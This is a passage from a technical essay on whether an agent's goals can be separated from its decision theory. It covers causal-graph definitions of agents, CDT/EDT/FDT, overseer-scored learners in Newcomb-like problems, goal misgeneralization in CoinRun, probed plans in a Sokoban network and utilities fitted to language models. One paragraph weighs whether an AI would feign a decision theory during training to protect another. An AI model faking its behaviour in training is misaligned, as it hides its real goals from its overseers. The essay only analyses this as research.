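A formalist could reply that the two readings are different notations for the same facts. That would be reasonable if we only wanted to predict the diner's order, but it doesn't answer her friend's question. We could also ask the diner. If she says the third dish reminded her how good the restaurant's noodles are, that seems to support the structural reading, but we would still need a reason to treat her considered opinion as the authority on what she wants. This fits Aronowitz's suggestion that the missing standard must be partly normative, though designed for imperfect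 agents.

### Changing the goal

The strongest argument that a split can be real comes from the definition of a planner. A planner specifies what the agent would do under every reward function, so a planner-reward pair also implies how she would act if her goal were different. We could test that by changing the goal and leaving everything else alone.

This is easy with the chess program that has separate modules for scoring positions and searching for moves. Suppose we replace its scoring module with one that gives high scores for losing pieces. If the modules are what they seem to be, the program will look several moves ahead for ways to lose its queen. If the indifferent pair were correct and the scores had no effect, it would play as before.

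The greedy pair fits the program's moves but fails the test of internal reality. Its reward function copies the program's whole policy, so a defender of the pair could say that we changed the reward function by changing the policy. He would then have to say that making the search one move shorter also gives the program a new goal. Because his reward function is spread over the entire program, he can't use it to explain why the two modules have such different effects.

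Even this test does not rule out the sign-reversed pair. Whatever module we install, we can read its high numbers as *bad* scores and still make the same prediction. For the chess program this may be only a change of notation, since a high number is good only in the sense that the search selects it. With a person we might have other evidence, such as whether she is pleased or distressed when she gets what she was pursuing.

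People are also harder to test because we can't replace their goals. We could pay a chess player to lose, but her underlying wish for money would stay the same, and her response to the payment is already part of her policy. To learn about her planner from this, we would have to assume that she plans for the goal we gave her the same way she plans for her own.

### A mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

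In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. We can draw the causes as a graph:

choice → position → cheese

Each of these variables also has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on the variable before it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter changes how slippery the ice is or where the cheese tends to be, gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, and sees whether its decision rule changes.

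| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

If the mouse adapts as in the last column, the experimenter draws arrows to the decision rule from both the ice and the cheese's location. He must then test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by making sure that whether it gets cheese doesn't depend on where it ends up. For instance, he could toss a coin to decide whether to feed it. A mouse that cares only about cheese will then stop adapting to the ice.

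The mouse's response to the cheese's mechanism is different because nothing further along the graph explains it. The response disappears only when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the cheese as the mouse's utility, the choice as its decision, and the mouse's position as only a means.

This procedure gives a precise meaning to the difference between wanting something and using it. It also recovers the correct graph, but the proof assumes that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation it faces. Without that assumption, a mouse that hated cheese and always chose what it expected to be worst would produce the same table. The experiments alone therefore show that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but not that it likes cheese. Moving the cheese doesn't change what the mouse likes, so these experiments, like the mazes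 discussed earlier, reveal more of its policy but not its planner.

### One graph, several decision theories

We can use the same kind of graph to change an agent's decision theory while holding her utilities fixed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) does this for Newcomb's problem. The agent's decision rule affects both her choice and the prediction, which the predictor bases on what sort of agent she is. Her payoff depends on the choice and the prediction.

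Let U be her utility, D her choice and D̃ her decision rule. We write do(D = d) for setting her choice to d from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Each theory tells her to maximize a different quantity:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, what she has observed]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), what she has observed]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Under EDT, the agent's choice is evidence about her decision rule and so about the prediction. Under CDT, setting the choice from outside breaks its link with the rule, so the prediction doesn't change. Under FDT, she sets the rule itself, which changes both the choice and the prediction. All three calculations use the same graph and utilities, which supports the claim that the supposition rule can vary independently of what she wants.

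MacDermott and colleagues obtain six theories by combining three ways of supposing with the choice of whether to take account of observations ("updateful") or not ("updateless").

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
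| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The three problems produce only four patterns of behaviour. An observer who knew that the agent wanted only money and a good result for herself would need more problems to distinguish EDT from updateful FDT, or updateless EDT from FDT.

Updateless CDT and FDT use the same formula but disagree about the version of the twin dilemma in which both players run copies of one program. If changing "my decision rule" means changing what happens when *my* copy runs, my twin's rule stays the same and I should defect. If it means changing what the program does wherever it runs, my twin's rule changes too and I should cooperate. The two theories therefore differ only in the graph they use, and one could describe their disagreement as a difference in beliefs about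 what depends on what. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover what would follow from changing the program everywhere it runs.

### Choosing the variables

These methods all require someone to choose the variables first. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* also needs a person to label each variable as a mechanism or as something a mechanism controls, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. The newer paper instead gives a system a graded score, based on how much better we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random.

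Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives the cheese's side a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, this prediction's average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets about 0.69, the highest possible value.

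A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but we still couldn't tell whether it dislikes cheese or likes cheese and acts against that preference.

A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese and 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. The measure can compare goals that we propose. If we allow any goal at all, including the goal of doing exactly what the mouse does, every mouse that follows a fixed rule gets the highest score, as in the greedy pair. The measure uses only behaviour and its effects, so a high score shows that a goal helps predict the mouse but doesn't show that anything in its brain corresponds to that goal.

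The choice of variables can even change how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues discuss *actor-critic*, a common design for learning systems in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed graph contains two agents, an actor that chooses the actions the critic rates highest and a critic that tries to make accurate estimates. A coarser graph of the same system contains a single agent that acts to influence the reward. Both graphs are accurate, much as we can describe a company either as one agent seeking profit or as many employees with different jobs.

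It also matters whether we include the process that created the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy usually stops adapting once training ends, so on this account the agent is the training process.

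## Agents trained by reward: two decision theories in one system

An engineer who builds a learning system usually writes its reward function and so doesn't have to infer it from the system's behaviour. But the engineer can't always specify the agent's goals separately from its decision theory, because a reward is often an estimate of how well things went, and in some situations making that estimate requires choosing between CDT and EDT. The way an agent learns from its rewards also affects its choices, even if nobody has given it a decision theory.

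### An overseer and an agent

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximize the score it receives from an overseer, which might be a person or a module attached to the agent. Oesterheld intends this as a model of reinforcement learning, where the reward function serves as the overseer. He considers a single choice by an agent that already has a model of the world, and assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

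The overseer cares about the state of the world and scores each action by its expected utility. Let U be the utility, a the action, o what the overseer observes of the world afterwards, and e any information about scoring that only she has. She can calculate the reward R in two ways:

- Ordinary expectation: R = E[U | a, o, e]
- Causal expectation: R = E[U | do(a), o, e]

As before, do(a) means setting the action from outside. The agent can also predict its reward in two ways:

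- Ordinary expectation: E[R | a]
- Causal expectation: E[R | do(a)]

Oesterheld says that an agent or overseer who uses the ordinary expectation follows EDT, and that one who uses the causal expectation follows CDT. This is a slightly odd way to describe the overseer, because she scores an action the agent has already taken. Causal decision theorists agree that an agent who has just taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem has probably found the opaque one empty, so a causal overseer should think that the ordinary expectation is the more accurate score. But the agent chooses by predicting its scores, and accurate scores may lead it to take one box, which she considers irrational. She has to decide whether she would rather score the agent accurately or have it make the choice she considers rational.

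### Visible and hidden payoffs

Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor and the usual sums of money. In one, the overseer sees how much money the agent received. In the other, somebody secretly spends the money on things the overseer values, and she sees only which boxes the agent took. We can again let utility equal dollars, and suppose that before the choice everyone thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

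When the overseer can see the payoff, her score is the amount of money. Both of her formulas give this score, because she learns nothing more from the agent's action once she has seen the result. The choice then depends on how the agent predicts the money. An EDT agent expects $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both, so it takes one. A CDT agent expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both, so it takes both.

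When the overseer can't see how much money the agent gets, she has to estimate it from the agent's action. If she follows EDT, she gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. If she follows CDT, the scores are 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's action directly causes its score, so CDT and EDT agents predict the same score for each action and choose whichever action she scores higher.

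| Agent | Overseer | Choice if the payoff is visible | Choice if the payoff is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

The agent's decision theory determines the choice when the payoff is visible, and the overseer's determines it when the payoff is hidden. Oesterheld proves that this holds for any such problem in which the overseer learns about the utility only from her observations or only from the action.

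His proof relies on the fact that nobody can expect new evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction. The overseer may know more than the agent, but the agent's best prediction of her estimate is its own. This works only if both average over outcomes, so the proof would not apply if the agent weighted its chances as Buchak's rule does.

### A decision theory inside the reward

A system with a CDT agent, an EDT overseer and a hidden payoff can be described in two ways. If we treat the overseer's utility function as that of the whole system, the system values money and follows EDT. If we look only at the agent, it follows CDT and values a reward that is 799,000 higher for taking one box.

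This agent is much like the causal imitator who disliked taking both boxes by an amount equivalent to $800,000. The difference of 1,000 is the money in the clear box. It seemed strange that the imitator's dislike had to change whenever she changed her mind about the predictor. Here the change is easy to explain, because the overseer recalculates the scores when she learns something new about the predictor. The agent's reward function contains the results of an evidential calculation, although someone who saw only the scores might take them for ordinary wants.

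We can also change the system's decision theory without changing the agent or the overseer's utility function. If we replace the EDT overseer with a CDT overseer who values money the same way, the system takes both boxes. But replacing the agent's decision theory has no effect while the payoff is hidden. An engineer's test of whether the parts are independent will therefore give different results depending on whether the engineer counts the overseer's formula as part of the reward or part of the decision theory.

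An engineer could try to keep decision theory out of the reward by rewarding only results the overseer has seen. This isn't always possible. Oesterheld's examples of hidden payoffs include cases where the agent's decision is correlated with those of agents in distant parts of the world, whose actions the overseer may never observe. The engineer may also prefer to leave decision theory to the overseer, but then she must assign the reward before she observes anything new, which makes the reward less accurate and may slow the agent's learning.

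### When the overseer sees part of the result

Real overseers often learn something from both the action and the world. Oesterheld discusses this only briefly, and concludes that an engineer who wants the overseer to use both sources needs to align the overseer's decision theory with the agent's. A simple intermediate case shows what can happen if the two theories aren't aligned.

Suppose the overseer sees the money with probability s and otherwise sees only the action. A CDT agent with an EDT overseer expects to gain 799,000 by taking one box if she doesn't see the money, and to lose 1,000 if she does. It takes one box when (1 − s) × 799,000 is more than s × 1,000, which is true when s is below 99.875%. An EDT agent with a CDT overseer expects to gain 799,000 by taking one box if she sees the money, and to lose 1,000 if she doesn't, so it takes one box when s is above 0.125%. If s is 50%,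 both systems take one box.

The result changes if the clear box holds $500,000. EDT then favours one box by $300,000, while CDT favours both by $500,000. If the overseer sees the money half the time, both of the mismatched systems take both boxes. In these intermediate cases, the choice depends on how often she sees the result and on the difference in expected payoff between the options under each decision theory, so neither the agent nor the overseer always determines it.

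In a sequence of choices, an agent or overseer who follows EDT also has to decide what counts as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found that EDT has two natural extensions to sequences while CDT has only one. In the first EDT extension, only the next action counts as evidence about what will happen next. In the second, the agent's whole plan does. When a predictor pays the agent on Monday for what he expects it to do on Tuesday, the agent's plan for Tuesday is relevant to Monday's payment only in the second extension.

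### Learners in a world that responds to them

Oesterheld's agent already has a decision theory. Engineers usually give a learning system a rule for learning from rewards instead, and the system's way of choosing results from that rule. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what behavior such a rule produces when the world responds to the agent's policy as well as to its individual actions.

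One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose an experimenter has the car drive carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may look better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, people start to cut in front of them, and journeys take longer than they did on the careful days of the experiment.

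Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action in each state. Such a learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries others, and updates its estimates as rewards arrive.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is a best action in the world as it is when the agent follows that policy. Decision theorists had already used this idea to debate whether a rational agent could stand by her decision after making it. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it must be ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner eventually chooses only actions with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges.

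To see why, suppose the learner had settled on a policy that wasn't ratifiable. At least one of the actions it took would earn less than another available action. Its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its policy, so it could not have settled on that policy.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. The clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. He knows the agent's policy but not which action it will happen to pick this time. The average rewards are

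- One box: 10p
- Both boxes: 10p + 5
- The whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5. A learner that starts at p = 1/2 earns an average of 5 when it takes one box and 10 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both averages fall. Since the gap between them stays the same, the learner keeps shifting until it always takes both and earns 5 instead of 10.

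This learner ends up choosing as CDT recommends, though nobody programmed it to ignore evidence about the opaque box. But value-based learners don't always follow CDT. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor foresees each individual action with fixed accuracy, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem. With a 90% reliable predictor and the usual sums, the learner's estimates approach the amounts that an EDT agent expects, and it learns to take one box. When the predictor knows only the policy, an individual action provides no further evidence about the opaque box, because the policy has already determined the chance that the box is full.

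The amount of exploration also matters. A learner that stops trying other actions may never find out that taking both boxes pays more. Bell and colleagues show that such a learner only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner could settle on always taking one box. An engineer who reduces exploration might therefore change which decision theory the system appears to follow without changing its reward function.

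The theorem also applies to a learner that plays a game against a copy of itself. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when it and its copy form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. So in the dilemma that Twinky and her clone faced, a value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on confessing. It would get five years in prison instead of the one year it would get with a policy of silence.

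### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists if the world responds to changes in the agent's policy without sudden jumps, but a learner may still fail to reach one.

In *Death in Damascus*, a problem that Gibbard and Harper introduced, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted her policy and is waiting in one of the cities. Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the learner faces the problem repeatedly. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, which earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy.

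A common kind of learner, *ε-greedy*, takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small share of trials, when it chooses at random. It never divides its choices equally. While Damascus has the higher estimate, the learner almost always stays there, and Death almost always finds it. The estimate for Damascus then falls until Aleppo's is higher, and the same thing happens in Aleppo, so the learner keeps switching cities and nearly always dies.

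*Softmax* learners choose better-looking actions more often, as a noisily rational person does, and their choices become less random over time. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy here, which is again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, for an average of about 6.7. They tried many rates at which the randomness faded, ran the learner at least 20,000 times at each rate, and judged each run after 5,000 steps. The learner reliably found the best policy if its randomness faded slowly enough.

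They also constructed a problem with three actions in which such a learner almost surely never settles on a policy. The only ratifiable policy takes each action equally often, but a learner close to it tends to move away from it.

A game of rock-paper-scissors shows that a learner can miss the best policy and fail to settle. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The learner would do best by always playing the same move, because every game would then be a draw. But if it always plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper would win. The learner moves towards paper, the opponent follows, and scissors then looks better. In five runs of each kind of learner, the policy kept cycling between moves. Bell and colleagues believe that neither kind can settle in this game, but they haven't proved it.

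### Valuing actions and valuing policies

The learner in Newcomb's problem goes wrong because it compares actions, while the prize depends on its policy. Suppose it instead chose a policy each week and recorded its earnings. Always taking one box would earn 10 per round, and always taking both would earn 5. If it then repeated the policy that had earned the most, it would take one box.

*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent ends up following EDT if it repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) reaches a similar result for agents with limited computing power. Agents that satisfy the theory generally choose as EDT recommends when the environment predicts them. The theory uses only the rewards that an agent actually obtains, so it doesn't need to specify what would have happened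 if the agent had chosen differently.

These results don't contradict the theorem about ratifiable policies, because the learners keep records of different things. If the predictor responds to the policy, a learner that keeps records of actions learns to take both boxes, while one that keeps records of policies learns to take one, even though the reward is the same.

Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy itself in small steps. The small Newcomb problem suggests that adjusting the policy directly isn't enough. If the agent raises p slightly, its average reward changes in two ways. The agent takes one box more often, which lowers the reward by 5 for each unit of p, and the predictor fills the opaque box more often, which raises it by 10. An update that includes both effects raises p until the agent always takes one box. But the usual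 update compares only the rewards of the actions the agent took, and treats the predictor's behaviour as fixed. It therefore includes the loss but omits the gain, so p falls to zero.

### Retraining and searching

Researchers in *performative reinforcement learning* study the same difficulty under other names. They call a policy *performatively stable* if no other policy would do better in the environment that the stable policy brings about, which is very close to being ratifiable. A *performatively optimal* policy earns the most once we take the environment's response into account. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable policy. In each round, the engineer deploys a policy, waits for the world to respond, and trains a new policy for the changed world. In Newcomb's problem, he would find the opaque box full after deploying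 a policy of taking one box, and the retrained agent would take both boxes.

Stable policies don't always exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which concerns predictions that affect what they predict, gives an example with a single best model but no stable one.

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) propose a method that looks for the optimal policy instead. It tries slightly different policies, compares the total reward each earns after the world has responded, and moves towards the better ones. They prove that it comes close to the optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, provided the world responds smoothly and the agent receives a bonus for choosing randomly. The bonus has to be large compared with the strength of the world's response.

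This condition is demanding. In the small Newcomb problem, a bonus large enough to meet it would make the best policy take one box only slightly more than half the time. Chen and Huang's method may work well in cases their proof doesn't cover. Without a bonus, the total reward in that problem rises steadily with p, so even a simple search over policies would reach p = 1.

Engineers don't always want an agent to consider how the world will respond to its actions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's present reward but raises the next one. The designers want it to care only about its present reward, so it should defect every time. Some learning algorithms produced agents that defected as intended, while others produced agents that cooperated with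 their future selves. All the agents received the same rewards, so the difference came from the algorithms.

### Building the rule into the agent

An engineer can also decide more directly how an agent compares its options. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that scores whole policies. When it doesn't assign probabilities to several possible worlds, it scores each policy by its expected reward in the worst one. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 1 and the opaque box may hold 10. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, and both boxes when it was below.

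They say that EDT also takes one box here but doesn't model the causes correctly, whereas their agent chooses for the right reason. The agent's choices can't show this, because an EDT agent switches at the same predictor accuracy q, where (2q − 1) × 10 = 1. The experiment is also weak evidence about learning, since they gave the agent the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

Their other experiments show that a reward function doesn't determine the evaluation rule either. In one, an agent chooses between two slot machines. In a risky world, the machine that pays out more often sometimes costs the player 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an agent that averaged over its beliefs but put the chance of a risky world at only 1% had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for an agent that prepared for the worst. When only 1% were risky, the cautious agent's median regret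 was 39.6, while an averaging agent with accurate beliefs had a median regret of 0.4.

The supposition rule can also depend on what an agent's model of the world includes. In most reinforcement learning, the agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions but treats its own policy as outside that world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealized agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent can learn that similar agents tend to act alike, and then treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, as EDT recommends. It can therefore cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas an agent that leaves itself out of its model defects. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a kind of equilibrium in which each does the best it can by its own beliefs, but this requires the possibilities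 each agent considers to include the true description of the world, including the agent itself.

Training could remove some of this cooperation. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers an AI that seeks reward on its current episode, meaning a single attempt at a task. If the AI gives up some of that reward because its choice is evidence that it will also cooperate in other episodes, training would gradually weaken this habit, since it reinforces actions according to the reward in their own episode. The post concludes that such an AI would probably come to follow CDT. It wouldn't pretend to follow CDT during training to protect another decision theory, because it wouldn't care about anything after the current episode.

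This argument is plausible for cooperation between episodes, but it doesn't apply to every Newcomb-like problem. If a predictor foresees the agent's action and gives the reward within the same episode, taking one box earns more reward, so training reinforces it. Training may also affect more than an agent's choices in its training problems. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that a language model became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory.

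## What trained networks reveal about their goals and reasoning

An engineer who has written an agent's reward function still doesn't know what goal the trained network has learned, because many different goals would have led to the same high-reward behaviour in training. Researchers have therefore put networks in unfamiliar situations, looked for plans and utilities in their internal activity, and asked language models to choose between outcomes.

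### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

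This is called *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent stays capable in the new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its reward function specified. The agent may have learned to want to go right. Or it may want the coin and assume the coin is at the end, as it was in every training level, in which case the fault is in its beliefs, which are part of its planner.

An agent that ignored the coin would still collect it sometimes by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent was therefore probably not aiming for the coin's actual position. The result doesn't show why, because an agent with a false belief about the coin's position would also collect it only by accident.

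Langosco and colleagues tested a third possibility, that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. When they made it possible to walk through the end wall, the agent kept going right all 114 times it got there. This is good evidence that the wall was not its goal, but weaker evidence against the coin, since an agent seeking the coin might have kept going after finding none at the wall.

The agent also ran past coins in plain view, so someone who thinks it wanted the coin must also claim that it couldn't recognize one away from the wall. This is possible, but it resembles defending expected utility by adding a new outcome whenever a choice doesn't fit the theory. We would need independent evidence that the agent was looking for coins and failing to recognize them.

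When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could find coins anywhere. These results help engineers train agents that seek coins, but they don't show whether the original agent had the wrong goal or a false belief, because they come from newly trained agents.

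Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They calculate the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than from an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they moved the goal, and a policy that still went to the old position had a probability above 0.999 of being an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

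This calculation requires an assumption about how an agent with a given goal would behave. The candidate goals in the grid world were also limited to reaching a particular square. The candidates didn't include an agent that wants to avoid a square but always does the opposite of what it wants, so the method can't rule out this sign-reversed pair of goal and decision theory.

### A critic that the actor ignores

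The CoinRun agent had an actor-critic design, in which a critic estimated future reward and an actor chose actions. We might expect these parts to correspond to a reward function and a planner. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game. It gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

The actor's behavior also didn't match the critic's estimates when the end wall was permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to go right.

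This is evidence against treating the critic as the actor's utility function. The critic guides the actor during training, but the actor chooses without it afterwards. The critic's output also combines wants with beliefs, because it estimates how much reward will follow. A high estimate at the wall could mean that the critic assigns value to the wall itself or that it predicts a coin there. So although the agent has two separate parts, they don't divide its decision process in the way that internal reality requires.

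### Plans in a Sokoban player

There is better evidence for a planner in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network built without a planning procedure or an explicit model of the game.

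*Linear probes* are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes trained only on the board, so the network itself had apparently computed much of this information.

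Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed routes from the boxes to the targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the network sometimes replaced a route that wouldn't work. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

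A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also changed the agent's internal plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

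| Patterns added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, from random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, from random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random probes varied a lot, but the trained probes did much better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the network contains something like a plan and acts on it, and so that the planning half of the split describes something real inside the network.

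Bush and colleagues intervened on the network to change the agent's route, but the boxes still had to end up on the same targets. They did not find a goal that they could change separately from the planning. To change the goal, we would have to make the network plan just as competently for something else, such as keeping every box off the targets. Making it represent a target on an empty square would only change its belief about the board. We can change the chess program's goal by replacing its scoring module. We may not be able to do the same with the Sokoban network, because its goal may be built into the way it searches.

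### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models can answer questions about a much wider range of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues repeated most questions ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

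They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much its utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

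Larger models gave more coherent answers. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit, more accurately for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

However, the fit assumes that the model is more likely to choose an outcome with higher utility. If we reverse the sign of every utility and assume that the model tends to choose the *worse* outcome, we get exactly the same probabilities. The formula also puts all the randomness into the utilities. We could instead suppose, as noisy rationality does, that the utilities are fixed and the model sometimes chooses badly. A good fit therefore shows that the answers are orderly, but it doesn't show that only one planner-reward pair fits them.

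Mazeika and colleagues also tested the evaluation rule. They asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. This is informative because they didn't assume that the models average utilities. But the sizes of the gaps between utilities come from the formula they assumed for randomness in the models' choices. With different gaps, the same choices could fit another rule, such as the geometric mean.

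The evidence that the models use these utilities internally is also incomplete. Linear probes on the larger models' internal activity recovered utilities almost as well as fitting them to the models' answers did. But Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether changing that activity changed the models' choices, a test that Bush and colleagues did run on the Sokoban plans.

### Order, wording and degree

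Some models chose the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it labeled. When they had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model expressing indifference when it has to choose. Treating these answers as indifference made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

This interpretation is reasonable, but it requires a normative assumption, like the judgement that a random number is no reason to pay more for chocolate. The model could have a preference about the letters themselves, or its tendency to answer "A" could hide a weak preference between the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that a model with stable preferences and no bias should give each letter half of the probability if both letters refer to the same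 investment portfolio.

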